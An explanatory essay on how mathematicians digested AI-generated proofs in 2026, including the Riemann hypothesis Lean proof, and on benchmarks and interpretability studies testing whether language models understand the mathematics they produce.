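OpenAI released a written proof. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, the company's coding assistant. The nine mathematicians published their own digested version the same month, with a complete proof in about four pages. The model had spread its moves over many ordinary primes, so it had to balance the number of primes against the sparseness of the system. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The nine also found the balancing "unnecessarily subtle", because number theorists had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. The model had also built its tower in steps of degree three, although steps of degree two are a little simpler. In its working, the model referred to "nuisances" in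 the simpler case, but the nine could not tell what these were.

Mathematicians could explain the proof quickly because they recognised nearly every part of it. Hendrik Lenstra had used the same kind of tower to construct error-correcting codes, and others had used it to pack balls in high dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted prime factors into classes in a similar way. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about points in the plane.

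The commentary works out one example in full, with the prime 101. Its ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of points would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor nᵋ reached 2. The example is this weak because it uses the smallest workable value of one parameter. Doubling that parameter would raise ε to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so improvements were easy to find once people understood the construction. Quanta Magazine reported substantial ones within weeks. The digested proof also implies that, for some whole numbers D, the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares grows exponentially as the number system gets larger. In any single system, that number grows more slowly than any power of D.

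### Results that people could explain almost at once

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps whose formulas are polynomials. One example is the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), which can be undone by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. Keller asked whether a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A counterexample is a list of polynomials, and checking it takes two calculations. One confirms that the determinant is a non-zero constant, and the other confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

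Claude Fable's July counterexample is in three dimensions. It extends to every higher dimension, because a map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm such an example without knowing why it works or how someone could have found it. Terence Tao wrote a digestion the same month to explain both.

In October, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The usual method sorts the list and then searches it in about n² steps, and most researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They also assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network.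 *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Vassilevska Williams says in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The new method saves almost no time in practice. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02, so the method saves less than 2% of the time even if each step takes as long as before. The refutation matters more for theory, because computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster, and those arguments no longer work as they stand.

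The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how much of its data a quantum computer has to read. If it reads T entries, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the entries. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has a variable with a sizeable influence on its value, unless the polynomial is nearly constant. An ordinary computer could then read the influential entry, substitute its value, and repeat with the remaining polynomial. After a moderate number of readings, it could predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs. So quantum computers would need exponentially fewer readings only on special inputs or on questions with more complicated answers.

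The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the argument and understood it.

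On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. An algorithm that makes random choices has solved it since 1995 in time proportional to the number of possible cables, and theirs is the first to match that speed without randomness. They wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they verified, simplified and clarified the model's output.

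In the 3SUM and spanning tree cases, specialists had digested the proofs before anyone else saw them. Any period when nobody understood them was private, so the public dates make digestion look faster than it was. Researchers are also more likely to write up a proof they can follow. These cases show that people can understand some AI proofs well, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

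### Fluids with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The second term on the left describes the fluid carrying its own motion along. On the right, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed, and f is an outside force such as stirring. Another equation keeps the fluid's volume constant. The Euler equations are the case ν = 0. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

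An outside force f makes breakdown easier to arrange, because one can choose a flow that breaks down and then define f as whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal. The hard part is choosing the flow so that f stays smooth. Without a force, the fluid has to break down by its own motion. OpenAI's September result allows a force, but the results that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced on 20 November do not. Williams describes their Navier–Stokes result as stronger than OpenAI's.

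Mathematicians understand the three results to different degrees. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof, but the steps in the two do not always match. For the Euler equations, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a proof that Tao calls human-readable, with a separate Lean version. The new Navier–Stokes paper is rougher. Tao writes that its strategy is broadly clear, but that it still needs work to become a professionally written proof.

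The proof uses a strategy that experts had expected. If a flow solves the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force, so does a copy shrunk by a factor λ, with speeds λ times as high and changes happening λ² times as fast. The strategy is to find a flow that repeatedly turns into its own shrunken copy. With λ = 2, for example, the speeds double in every cycle and each cycle takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first cycle takes one second, all of them together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speeds grow without bound as that time approaches. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find a flow that almost does this, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

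A specialist can grasp this plan without reading the details, much as specialists could follow the plan of the Kepler proof before they were sure it was correct. But the specialist may still not know why the approximate flow exists, because a computer found it numerically. Better mathematics came quickly in this case, as the unforced result appeared ten weeks after OpenAI's. But that result follows an older plan, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI's proof contributed to it.

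### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October deal with 372 problems in many fields, and a specialist may find some of the manuscripts easy to explain and others hard. All of them are harder to understand because no person signed them. Kakaes reports that OpenAI has named no human authors on its results since the unit distance proof in May. When he asked about one of the papers, a spokesperson replied that everyone at the company had contributed to it.

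David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, told Kakaes that an author has traditionally had the idea, written the text, taken responsibility for mistakes and been able to answer further questions. A language model, he said, can't fill all of these roles. Answering questions matters most for digestion, because a reader who gets stuck on a human paper can write to its author. OpenAI does correct mistakes, and withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). But correcting a sign takes much less understanding than explaining where an idea came from.

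A new preprint server called Hexagon requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of it the person understands. These disclosures will depend on contributors' honesty, and people often overestimate how well they understand something. Even so, the disclosures would record understanding for each paper, which journals have never done.

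At least one reader, Alpöge, found something he could use among OpenAI's results. He wrote that the company had quietly included an argument named after the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, and that he immediately recognised it as a weaker form of a method from the 1960s. The timeline of his work on the Riemann hypothesis begins with that method on 6 October. He got more out of the argument than its author had pointed out, which is how digesting an argument normally leads to new results.

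### The Riemann hypothesis

The method that Alpöge recognised is due to Sergei Stepanov, who used it in 1969 to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses a polynomial to bound the number of solutions. A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a zero m times if the polynomial's first m − 1 derivatives are also zero there. So if one can build such a polynomial that vanishes m times at each of the N solutions, then mN is at most d, and N is at most d/m. A larger m for the same degree gives a better bound.

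Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nothing can vanish m times. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the Riemann proof imitates repeated vanishing with its chain of theta lifts. A longer chain corresponds to a larger m. This partly explains what Claude's choice of √X is for, but not why that length works.

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months before the release, and the steps in his timeline run from 6 October to 16 November. He chose the analogy with Stepanov, but described himself as "out of my element" later in the work, because he had little mastery of the highly symmetric functions that theta lifts connect. He described some of the later steps by paraphrasing Claude's summaries, and warned that parts of the paraphrase might make no sense. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain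 the proof from end to end. A number theorist who read Alpöge's announcement told Kakaes that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

His joke about 250,000 pages added to the confusion, since the written version had about 60,000, according to Landymore. Maier reports that Thomas Bloom had said the length surprised him more than the claim itself. Much of the text was padding. Alpöge opened the version Claude had written and found that Theorem 1 began with the statement that a number different from 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

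Alpöge expected that others would simplify the argument soon, and volunteers began with the Lean code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that a project called rh-trim found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. But automatic pruning could remove only about 8% of the code, and the pruned version never compiled.

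Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic did much better by rewriting the proof with Claude. They posted a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines that includes explanations and a guide to its structure. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 written pages, assuming the original ratio of 250,000 pages to 14.7 million lines. If the original were 60,000 pages, the estimate would fall to about 300. Both figures are probably too low, since code written to be short packs more into each line. Even so, a proof of this size would no longer be unusual, since Klainerman's proof about black holes is longer.

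Others have worked on the ideas in the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* explains the two well-understood steps that follow the proof's one hard estimate. Both steps concern the difference between a weighted count of the primes up to y and its expected value. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference, with a height of roughly y to the power of the zero's real part. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height about y^0.6.

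The hard estimate shows that a combination of such differences never rises above y^(1/2 + 9ε), with ε as small as one chooses, on certain stretches of numbers y. Each stretch runs from some Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such stretches as far out as one likes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* then sketches why no zero can have a real part above 1/2, since the wave from such a zero would eventually exceed this bound. Finally, the zeta function's non-trivial zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6, which the previous step has ruled out. All the non-trivial zeros must therefore have real part exactly 1/2.

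Lean has also checked these two deductions separately, with the ceiling as an assumption. A reader can therefore learn and trust the second half of the proof without reading the first. Buzzard's remark that nobody knows why the theorem is true now applies mainly to the ceiling.

Rubinstein has also made a start on that. His guide proves two supporting estimates from published theorems, works through the simplest case in full, and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. It leaves 13 hypotheses unproved, but states them in the classical language of number theory, so specialists can take them on one at a time. He wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems, so AI is also contributing to the effort to understand the proof. If the guide's explanations are right, this would be evidence that a model can explain a proof that no person could explain alone.

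On 1 December, eleven days after the release, someone other than Alpöge presented the proof to mathematicians. The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it at Cambridge, and hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A talk like this isn't enough to satisfy Tao's rule, because a speaker can present a strategy well without being able to answer every question about the estimate behind it. According to Torres, Aaronson expected in November that extracting the ideas would take years.

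New results have followed from the theorem sooner than from its proof. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without the assumption. Maier mentions Robin's inequality: for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × log log n, where γ is about 0.577. At 5,040, the divisors add up to 19,344, slightly more than the formula's 19,237. Volunteers proved the inequality by combining the new Lean code with an older formal proof that the Riemann hypothesis implies it, and they did not need to understand the code's 17 million lines.

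A person or a model does have to understand the method to use it on a new problem. Alpöge expects the argument to extend to a wider family of functions than the one his code covers. In the unit distance case, by contrast, little depended on whether Erdős's conjecture was true, but people could soon improve the construction because they understood it.

### What separates the cases

| Result | What came out | Who could explain it, and when | What followed |
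|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | May: written proof | Nine mathematicians, the same month | A simpler, more general proof, and better bounds within weeks |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | July: explicit counterexample | Tao, the same month | Counterexamples in all higher dimensions |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | October: paper by two specialists | Its authors, on release | Many arguments about other algorithms need a new basis |
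| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | November: proof with Lean certificate | Specialists, the same month | A limit on quantum savings for most inputs |
| Minimum spanning trees | November: paper by three specialists | Its authors, on release | A linear-time method without randomness |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | September: paper and differing Lean proof | Partly understood | A stronger result ten weeks later |
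| Euler without a force | November: readable paper and Lean proof | Its authors, on release | Too early to tell |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | November: rough paper and Lean proof | Strategy clear on release, details less so | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's 372 problems | October: 722 unsigned manuscripts | Varies from paper to paper | Varies from paper to paper |
| Riemann hypothesis | November: Lean code only | The last two steps within days, the main estimate not yet | Many theorems no longer need an assumption |

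Neither a problem's fame nor its age accounts for the pattern, since the unit distance conjecture had stood for 80 years and people could explain its disproof within a month. Counterexamples may be easier to understand than proofs of general statements, but specialists also understood the general Aaronson–Ambainis theorem quickly. The Riemann proof, the least understood result, has been out for only two weeks, which is a short time to study anything so large. But the spanning tree algorithm came out three days later, and its authors could explain it from the start.

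Two differences seem to matter more. The quickly understood results use ideas that a few specialists already knew between them, whereas the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, as Filippo Nuccio remarked in a comment that Torres cites. In several of the quick cases, specialists also rewrote the model's proof before releasing it, while Alpöge released the Riemann proof first and left the writing for later. When to release a proof is partly a choice, so this second difference exaggerates how much harder the Riemann proof is to understand.

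The Euler and Riemann proofs can be compared more closely because Alpöge worked on both with heavy use of AI and released them on the same day. He and two co-authors wrote a proof of the Euler result that people can read. He had no co-authors on the Riemann proof, which went beyond the mathematics he knew, and he could offer only the Lean code.

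## Tests of whether models understand the mathematics they do

Nobody can yet explain the whole Riemann proof, but people can still question the model that found it. If understanding consists of abilities that carry over to new cases, as Avigad argues, the questions have to be ones that a model would get wrong if it had only memorised the material.

The damaged chessboard, which dominoes can't cover because its missing corners have the same colour, shows how to write such questions. The puzzle is famous, so a model that answers correctly may only be repeating what it has read. An examiner could learn more in several ways:

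- Change the problem by removing two corners on the same side. These have different colours, and a covering is easy to find: lay three dominoes along the damaged edge and four along each of the seven lines parallel to it.
- Ask for the same idea in a new setting, such as covering a 10-by-10 board with straight tiles four squares long. The ordinary chessboard colouring proves nothing here, because each tile covers two squares of each colour and the board has 50 of each. Four colours in diagonal stripes prove that it's impossible, because each tile covers one square of each colour, but the colours appear 25, 26, 25 and 24 times.
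- Ask for the error in the claim that dominoes can cover any board with equal numbers of dark and light squares. (Remove a corner's two neighbours, and two squares of the corner's own colour somewhere else. The colours balance, but no domino can cover the corner.)
- Ask which fact the original argument depends on, the colours of the missing corners or the number of squares left.

A wrong answer can have causes other than a lack of understanding. Someone who understands multiplication perfectly may still make a mistake in a long calculation. How people do on the same questions also matters, but researchers who test models often don't measure this.

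### Defining a concept and using it

An exam includes only a few of the possible questions about a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and call the correct interpretation f*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that if a person's interpretation agrees with f* on all of them, it must be f*.

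A model might pass a test that would show understanding in a person, yet misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Suppose the only mistakes people made about primes were to count 1 as prime and to count every odd number above 1 as prime. Asking whether 1 and 9 are prime would then be enough to test a person's understanding. But a model might answer both correctly and still classify every number above 1,000 ending in 7 as prime. No person makes that mistake, so no examiner would think to test for it.

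Their study used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. In game theory, for instance, one strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the opponent does, and a model might have to invent a game in which a particular player has such a strategy. The models failed 40% of the time when inventing examples, and equally often when editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When judging whether a given example fitted, they were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

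Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they support this with examples instead of scores from human test-takers. Research on mathematics teaching gives some reason to doubt the claim. Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus found in 1989 that many students who gave the textbook definition of a function ignored it when deciding whether particular examples were functions. So even in people, giving a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection with a simulation that credited a model with understanding only if it also judged several examples correctly. The models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further examples.

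Some of the failures look more like a missing ability than a missing concept. GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake. A language model receives words as tokens, without their sounds. Someone deaf from birth might make the same mistake while understanding what a rhyme scheme is.

In a second experiment, the models marked their own work. Each model produced an example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves the most, scoring 0.64 and 0.61 on the scale where 1 means guessing. Each model also wrote new questions about a topic, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 did best of nine models on this second measure and GPT-4o came third. Gemini 2.0 did worst, though it had rarely contradicted itself on the first measure.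 If both measures reflected how well a model grasps concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

The rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are much stronger, and none of the three subjects was pure mathematics. The idea of a keystone is still useful. Solving a famous open problem has always been a keystone for people, since nobody could do it without understanding the subject. The argument from success works only if solving one is also a keystone for models, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain why that needs separate evidence.

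### Changing a problem whose answer is known

The best-known tests of this kind are now out of date. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changed the names and numbers in 100 school word problems, which lowered most models' scores slightly. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, one of the strongest models then available, by 17.5 percentage points, and that of the weakest by about 65.

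Children make the same kind of mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 combined the numbers and gave an age. They could add, and presumably knew that a ship's cargo doesn't determine its captain's age, but school had taught them to assume that every number in a word problem is needed. A model trained on similar problems may have picked up the same habit, so its failure is evidence of that habit more than of an inability to count.

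*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the most difficult problems in a standard collection of competition mathematics and changed each in two ways. One change left the original method of solution intact, and the other made that method fail while keeping the wording nearly the same. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the second kind than on the originals. Huang and colleagues found that models often applied a method they had learned without checking whether it still suited the problem.

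This is closer to what matters in mathematics, because a person who understands a method knows when it will fail. But people also get stuck on familiar methods. In a 1942 experiment, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice. After several problems with this solution, Luchins gave people jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The old method gives 42. Many people failed to see that they could simply subtract 3 from 28, although those who had not practised the old method found this easy. A drop in a model's score shows that habit plays a part in its performance, as it does in people's, so the size of the drop is informative only when compared with the drop in people's scores.

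A third kind of change makes a problem longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues had models write out solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023. Beyond a certain number of discs the models almost always failed, even when the researchers gave them the method. This doesn't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle, because few people who understand it could write out 1,023 moves without a slip. Asking a model for a short program that prints the moves would be a better test of whether it has grasped the pattern. Alex Lawsen also pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

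### Problems with no published solution

Testing models on open or unpublished problems removes the worry that they have memorised the answers. But Tao points out that companies announce successes more readily than failures, and often leave out how many attempts the model made, the computing cost and how much humans helped. Mathematicians set up First Proof in 2026 to get fairer evidence. They contributed problems that they had solved in their own research and whose solutions, as far as they knew, nobody had posted.

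The first round, in February, was informal. The organisers released ten problems and withheld the answers while people tried to solve them with AI. AI systems appear to have solved as many as eight at least in part, but people also circulated many confidently written proofs that were wrong. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that a model would offer a solution about 90% of the time. One contributor had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which an internet archive had preserved.

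The second round was a proper experiment. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) report in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems each received ten new problems and had to answer without further contact with the organisers. The organisers later published the referees' reports, the costs and the systems' logs. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Seven problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems, so that total does not show what any one system could do.

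Most research mathematicians would do worse, since the problems came from many fields and few people could solve one far outside their own. The three failures are therefore weak evidence of a lack of understanding. The seven successes are better evidence of understanding than a high score on altered school problems, because the systems had to find arguments that nobody had posted. But the referees could only grade the finished answers. They could not ask a system what would happen without a particular assumption, as an examiner would ask a doctoral student who handed in the same proof.

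Acuaviva and Acuaviva also tested models on problems in Banach space theory, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. One was a research-level problem made by altering the Elton–Odell theorem. The theorem says that any such space contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε > 0. In the simplest space, for example, the unit vectors along the axes are all √2 apart. The altered problem asked whether this still holds in spaces with complex numbers if two vectors count as the same when multiplying one by a complex number of size 1 gives the other. This makes vectors harder to keep apart, because the distance between two of them is now measured after rotating one as close as possible to the other. Mathematicians knew that all the distances could be kept above 1, but not whether they could be kept at least 1 +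 ε in every space.

The model proved that one can. Repeating the Elton–Odell proof would not have been enough, because the original theorem does not cover rotated vectors. Acuaviva and Acuaviva report that no mathematician supplied the next lemma or chose how to use an intermediate result, though they did choose which outputs to check and corrected minor mistakes. Their paper presents five such results, which show that models can adapt research methods to changed problems, but not how reliably they do so.

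### Finding errors in other people's proofs

A model that understands an argument should notice when the argument goes wrong. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Being asked for a proof may have encouraged this, since students also tend to assume that a question they have been set has an answer, an assumption that a reader looking for mistakes would not make.

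People used models in that second way on Alessandro Masullo's draft about the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Ravi Vakil released the draft about a year earlier than planned, in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), where he wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been looking closely at it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. A person would have to read about two pages a minute to get through all 940 pages in that time.

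The Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？*, relays the mathematician John Baez's list of problems in a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One key calculation appeared to be wrong, and an inference elsewhere did not follow. The section meant to derive the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, and the draft did not yet state or prove the main theorem. Masullo said he knew the draft contained many errors and had meant to spend about a year revising it. Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

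Anyone who turned to the right page could see that the main theorem was missing. Finding a wrong calculation or a bad inference in new research is harder, and models evidently helped people do it quickly. This is good evidence that models can follow specialised arguments that were not in their training data. It's weaker evidence that they grasped Masullo's overall plan, because checking a step against the few lines before it is often enough to show that it's false. People also chose which reported errors to pass on, and nobody has published how many of the models' reports were false alarms.

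Human readers are not a high standard to compare models with. In 2003, the education researchers Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates whether four student-written proofs of a simple theorem were correct, and their first judgments were about as accurate as guessing. Experts do much better, but Conrad needed months with Masullo's draft. Models seem to work far faster than human experts, but their ability to see the purpose of a long argument seems uneven.

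### Judging what matters

Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing, told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may come to spend more of their time judging how deep and significant ideas are. First Proof did not test whether models can do this, because its organisers chose the problems and its referees graded only correctness and exposition.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva came closer to testing it. They built an automated system that searched papers for open questions, selected some and tried to solve them. But people chose the problems behind the paper's five featured results, because they wanted questions whose answers would be a real advance in the field. The automated search targeted questions narrow enough to attack, so it doesn't show whether a model could have recognised the more important ones. Acuaviva and Acuaviva also judged for themselves how significant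 the answers were.

A more direct test could present a model with pairs of research questions, have it choose the one in each pair that is more worth pursuing, and compare its choices with those of experts. The scores would be hard to interpret. If the model agreed with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs, that would be only weak evidence of any judgement at all, because random guessing would score at least that well about 3% of the time. Experts also disagree with one another, so a model could have sensible preferences and still not match theirs. A model that preferred more ambitious questions, for instance, would lose points wherever the experts valued feasibility.

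Examiners could avoid this problem by comparing a model's choices with what happens later. Mathematicians quickly found further uses for the method that solved the cap-set problem, and a reader with good judgement might have predicted this from the proof. The model would have to judge new papers, because it has probably read about what came of old ones, and the examiners would have to wait for the results. People sometimes fail this test too. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson advised the French Academy of Sciences against approving Galois's memoir on equations, which he found unclear, and it remained unpublished until 1846.

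Gowers's complaint that models lack a sense of which directions are fruitful concerns a similar judgement. It is based on one mathematician's conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, which newer models have surpassed. A model that can try thousands of directions may solve hard problems without being good at choosing between them, so success at proof doesn't refute the complaint.

### Explaining a proof

Education researchers have a way to test whether someone understands a particular proof. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues proposed seven kinds of question for undergraduates. Three are about what a single statement in the proof means, what role it plays in the logic, and what justifies it. For the other four, the student has to summarise the whole proof, divide it into parts, apply its method elsewhere and illustrate it with an example.

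The difference between the two groups matters especially for machines. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate it with Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer built from falling dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. If someone enters 641 and a certain domino stays standing, one can truthfully say that it stood because none of its neighbours fell, and then say the same of the neighbours. The useful explanation is that 641 is prime, and that this domino falls only when the machine finds a divisor. A model with a Lean proof can always give the first kind of answer, because every step follows from earlier ones, but only the second kind would help a mathematician.

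Models have a mixed record at explaining their mathematics. Tao notes that AI-written papers often leave out how a result relates to earlier work and the overview that would let readers decide whether an argument is worth their time. When Claude raised the lower bound on the share of zeta zeros that lie on Riemann's line, it wrote a paper and a formal proof, but Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study the paper and write a concise note for experts. Maier reports that the Riemann code has no comments, though volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it.

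These cases show what models and their users produced, but the models may have been able to explain more. Checking a Lean proof doesn't require comments, so Claude had little reason to write any. When Sernau and Rubinstein asked for explanations, AI systems helped them produce a readable edition of the proof and a long guide to it. People can also leave out explanations when nobody asks for them. Thurston understood foliations deeply, but his early papers on them drove readers out of the field. The guide is better evidence of understanding than the original code, but Rubinstein worked with three systems and organised the material himself, so it's hard to say how much any one system understood.

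Alpöge expects the argument to extend to a wider family of functions, which would allow a more decisive test. Before attempting an extension, a model could predict which steps will carry over unchanged, which will fail, and how long the chain of theta lifts will have to be. Number theorists could then compare these predictions with the finished proof. A model that understands why √X is the right length should get most of them right, whereas one that only searches until something works would have no basis for them. The test also does not rely on a model's account of how it found the first proof, which may not match the computation that produced it.

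## What interpretability shows about how models do mathematics

Researchers can check a model's account of its own work by looking inside the network. A computer can record every number the network calculates as it runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Interpreting those numbers is much harder. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* points out that the engineers who built Deep Blue could have explained every number in it, because they had put each one there for a reason. Nobody chose the numbers in a language model, since training adjusts them automatically.

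Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a model performs. Most of what they have established about how models do mathematics concerns addition, where they can test every question in a given range and already know the answers.

### How researchers test a claim about a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each with many simple units called neurons. The number a neuron produces for an input is its activation. Researchers start by looking for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something meaningful. For example, they might notice that a neuron becomes active whenever a sum ends in 5, or they might train a simple program, called a probe, to read the answer to a sum from the activations in one layer.

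A pattern like this is only a candidate explanation, because a network can carry information it never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as they predicted. In one technique, activation patching, they replace activations from one run with those from another. Suppose they think certain activations represent the first number in a sum. They save those activations while the model computes 12 + 30, then insert them while it computes 47 + 30. If they are right, the answer should change from 77 to 42, and swapping other activations should not have this effect. Researchers can also switch off a group of neurons (ablation) and check whether the model gets worse at the problems that should need them.

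In 2024, several language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce looked at which parts of a small model became most active when it made this mistake. Some of these parts usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes the demonstration in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, applauded it but notes that the same fix would be trivial in a five-line program. The demonstration also doesn't explain how the model compares decimals when it gets them right.

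### How a small network learned to add

The best-understood case is a small network that does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 is 2, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to do the same on a 113-hour clock. Each network received two symbols, a and b, and had to produce the symbol for the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. At the start of training, nothing in the network indicated that the 113 symbols stood for numbers.

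The trained network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a clock with seven hours, for example, each hour takes up 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. To add 5 and 4, the network would add angles of about 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The total is about 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. This is correct because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

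The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry, where w is the angle of one hour:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

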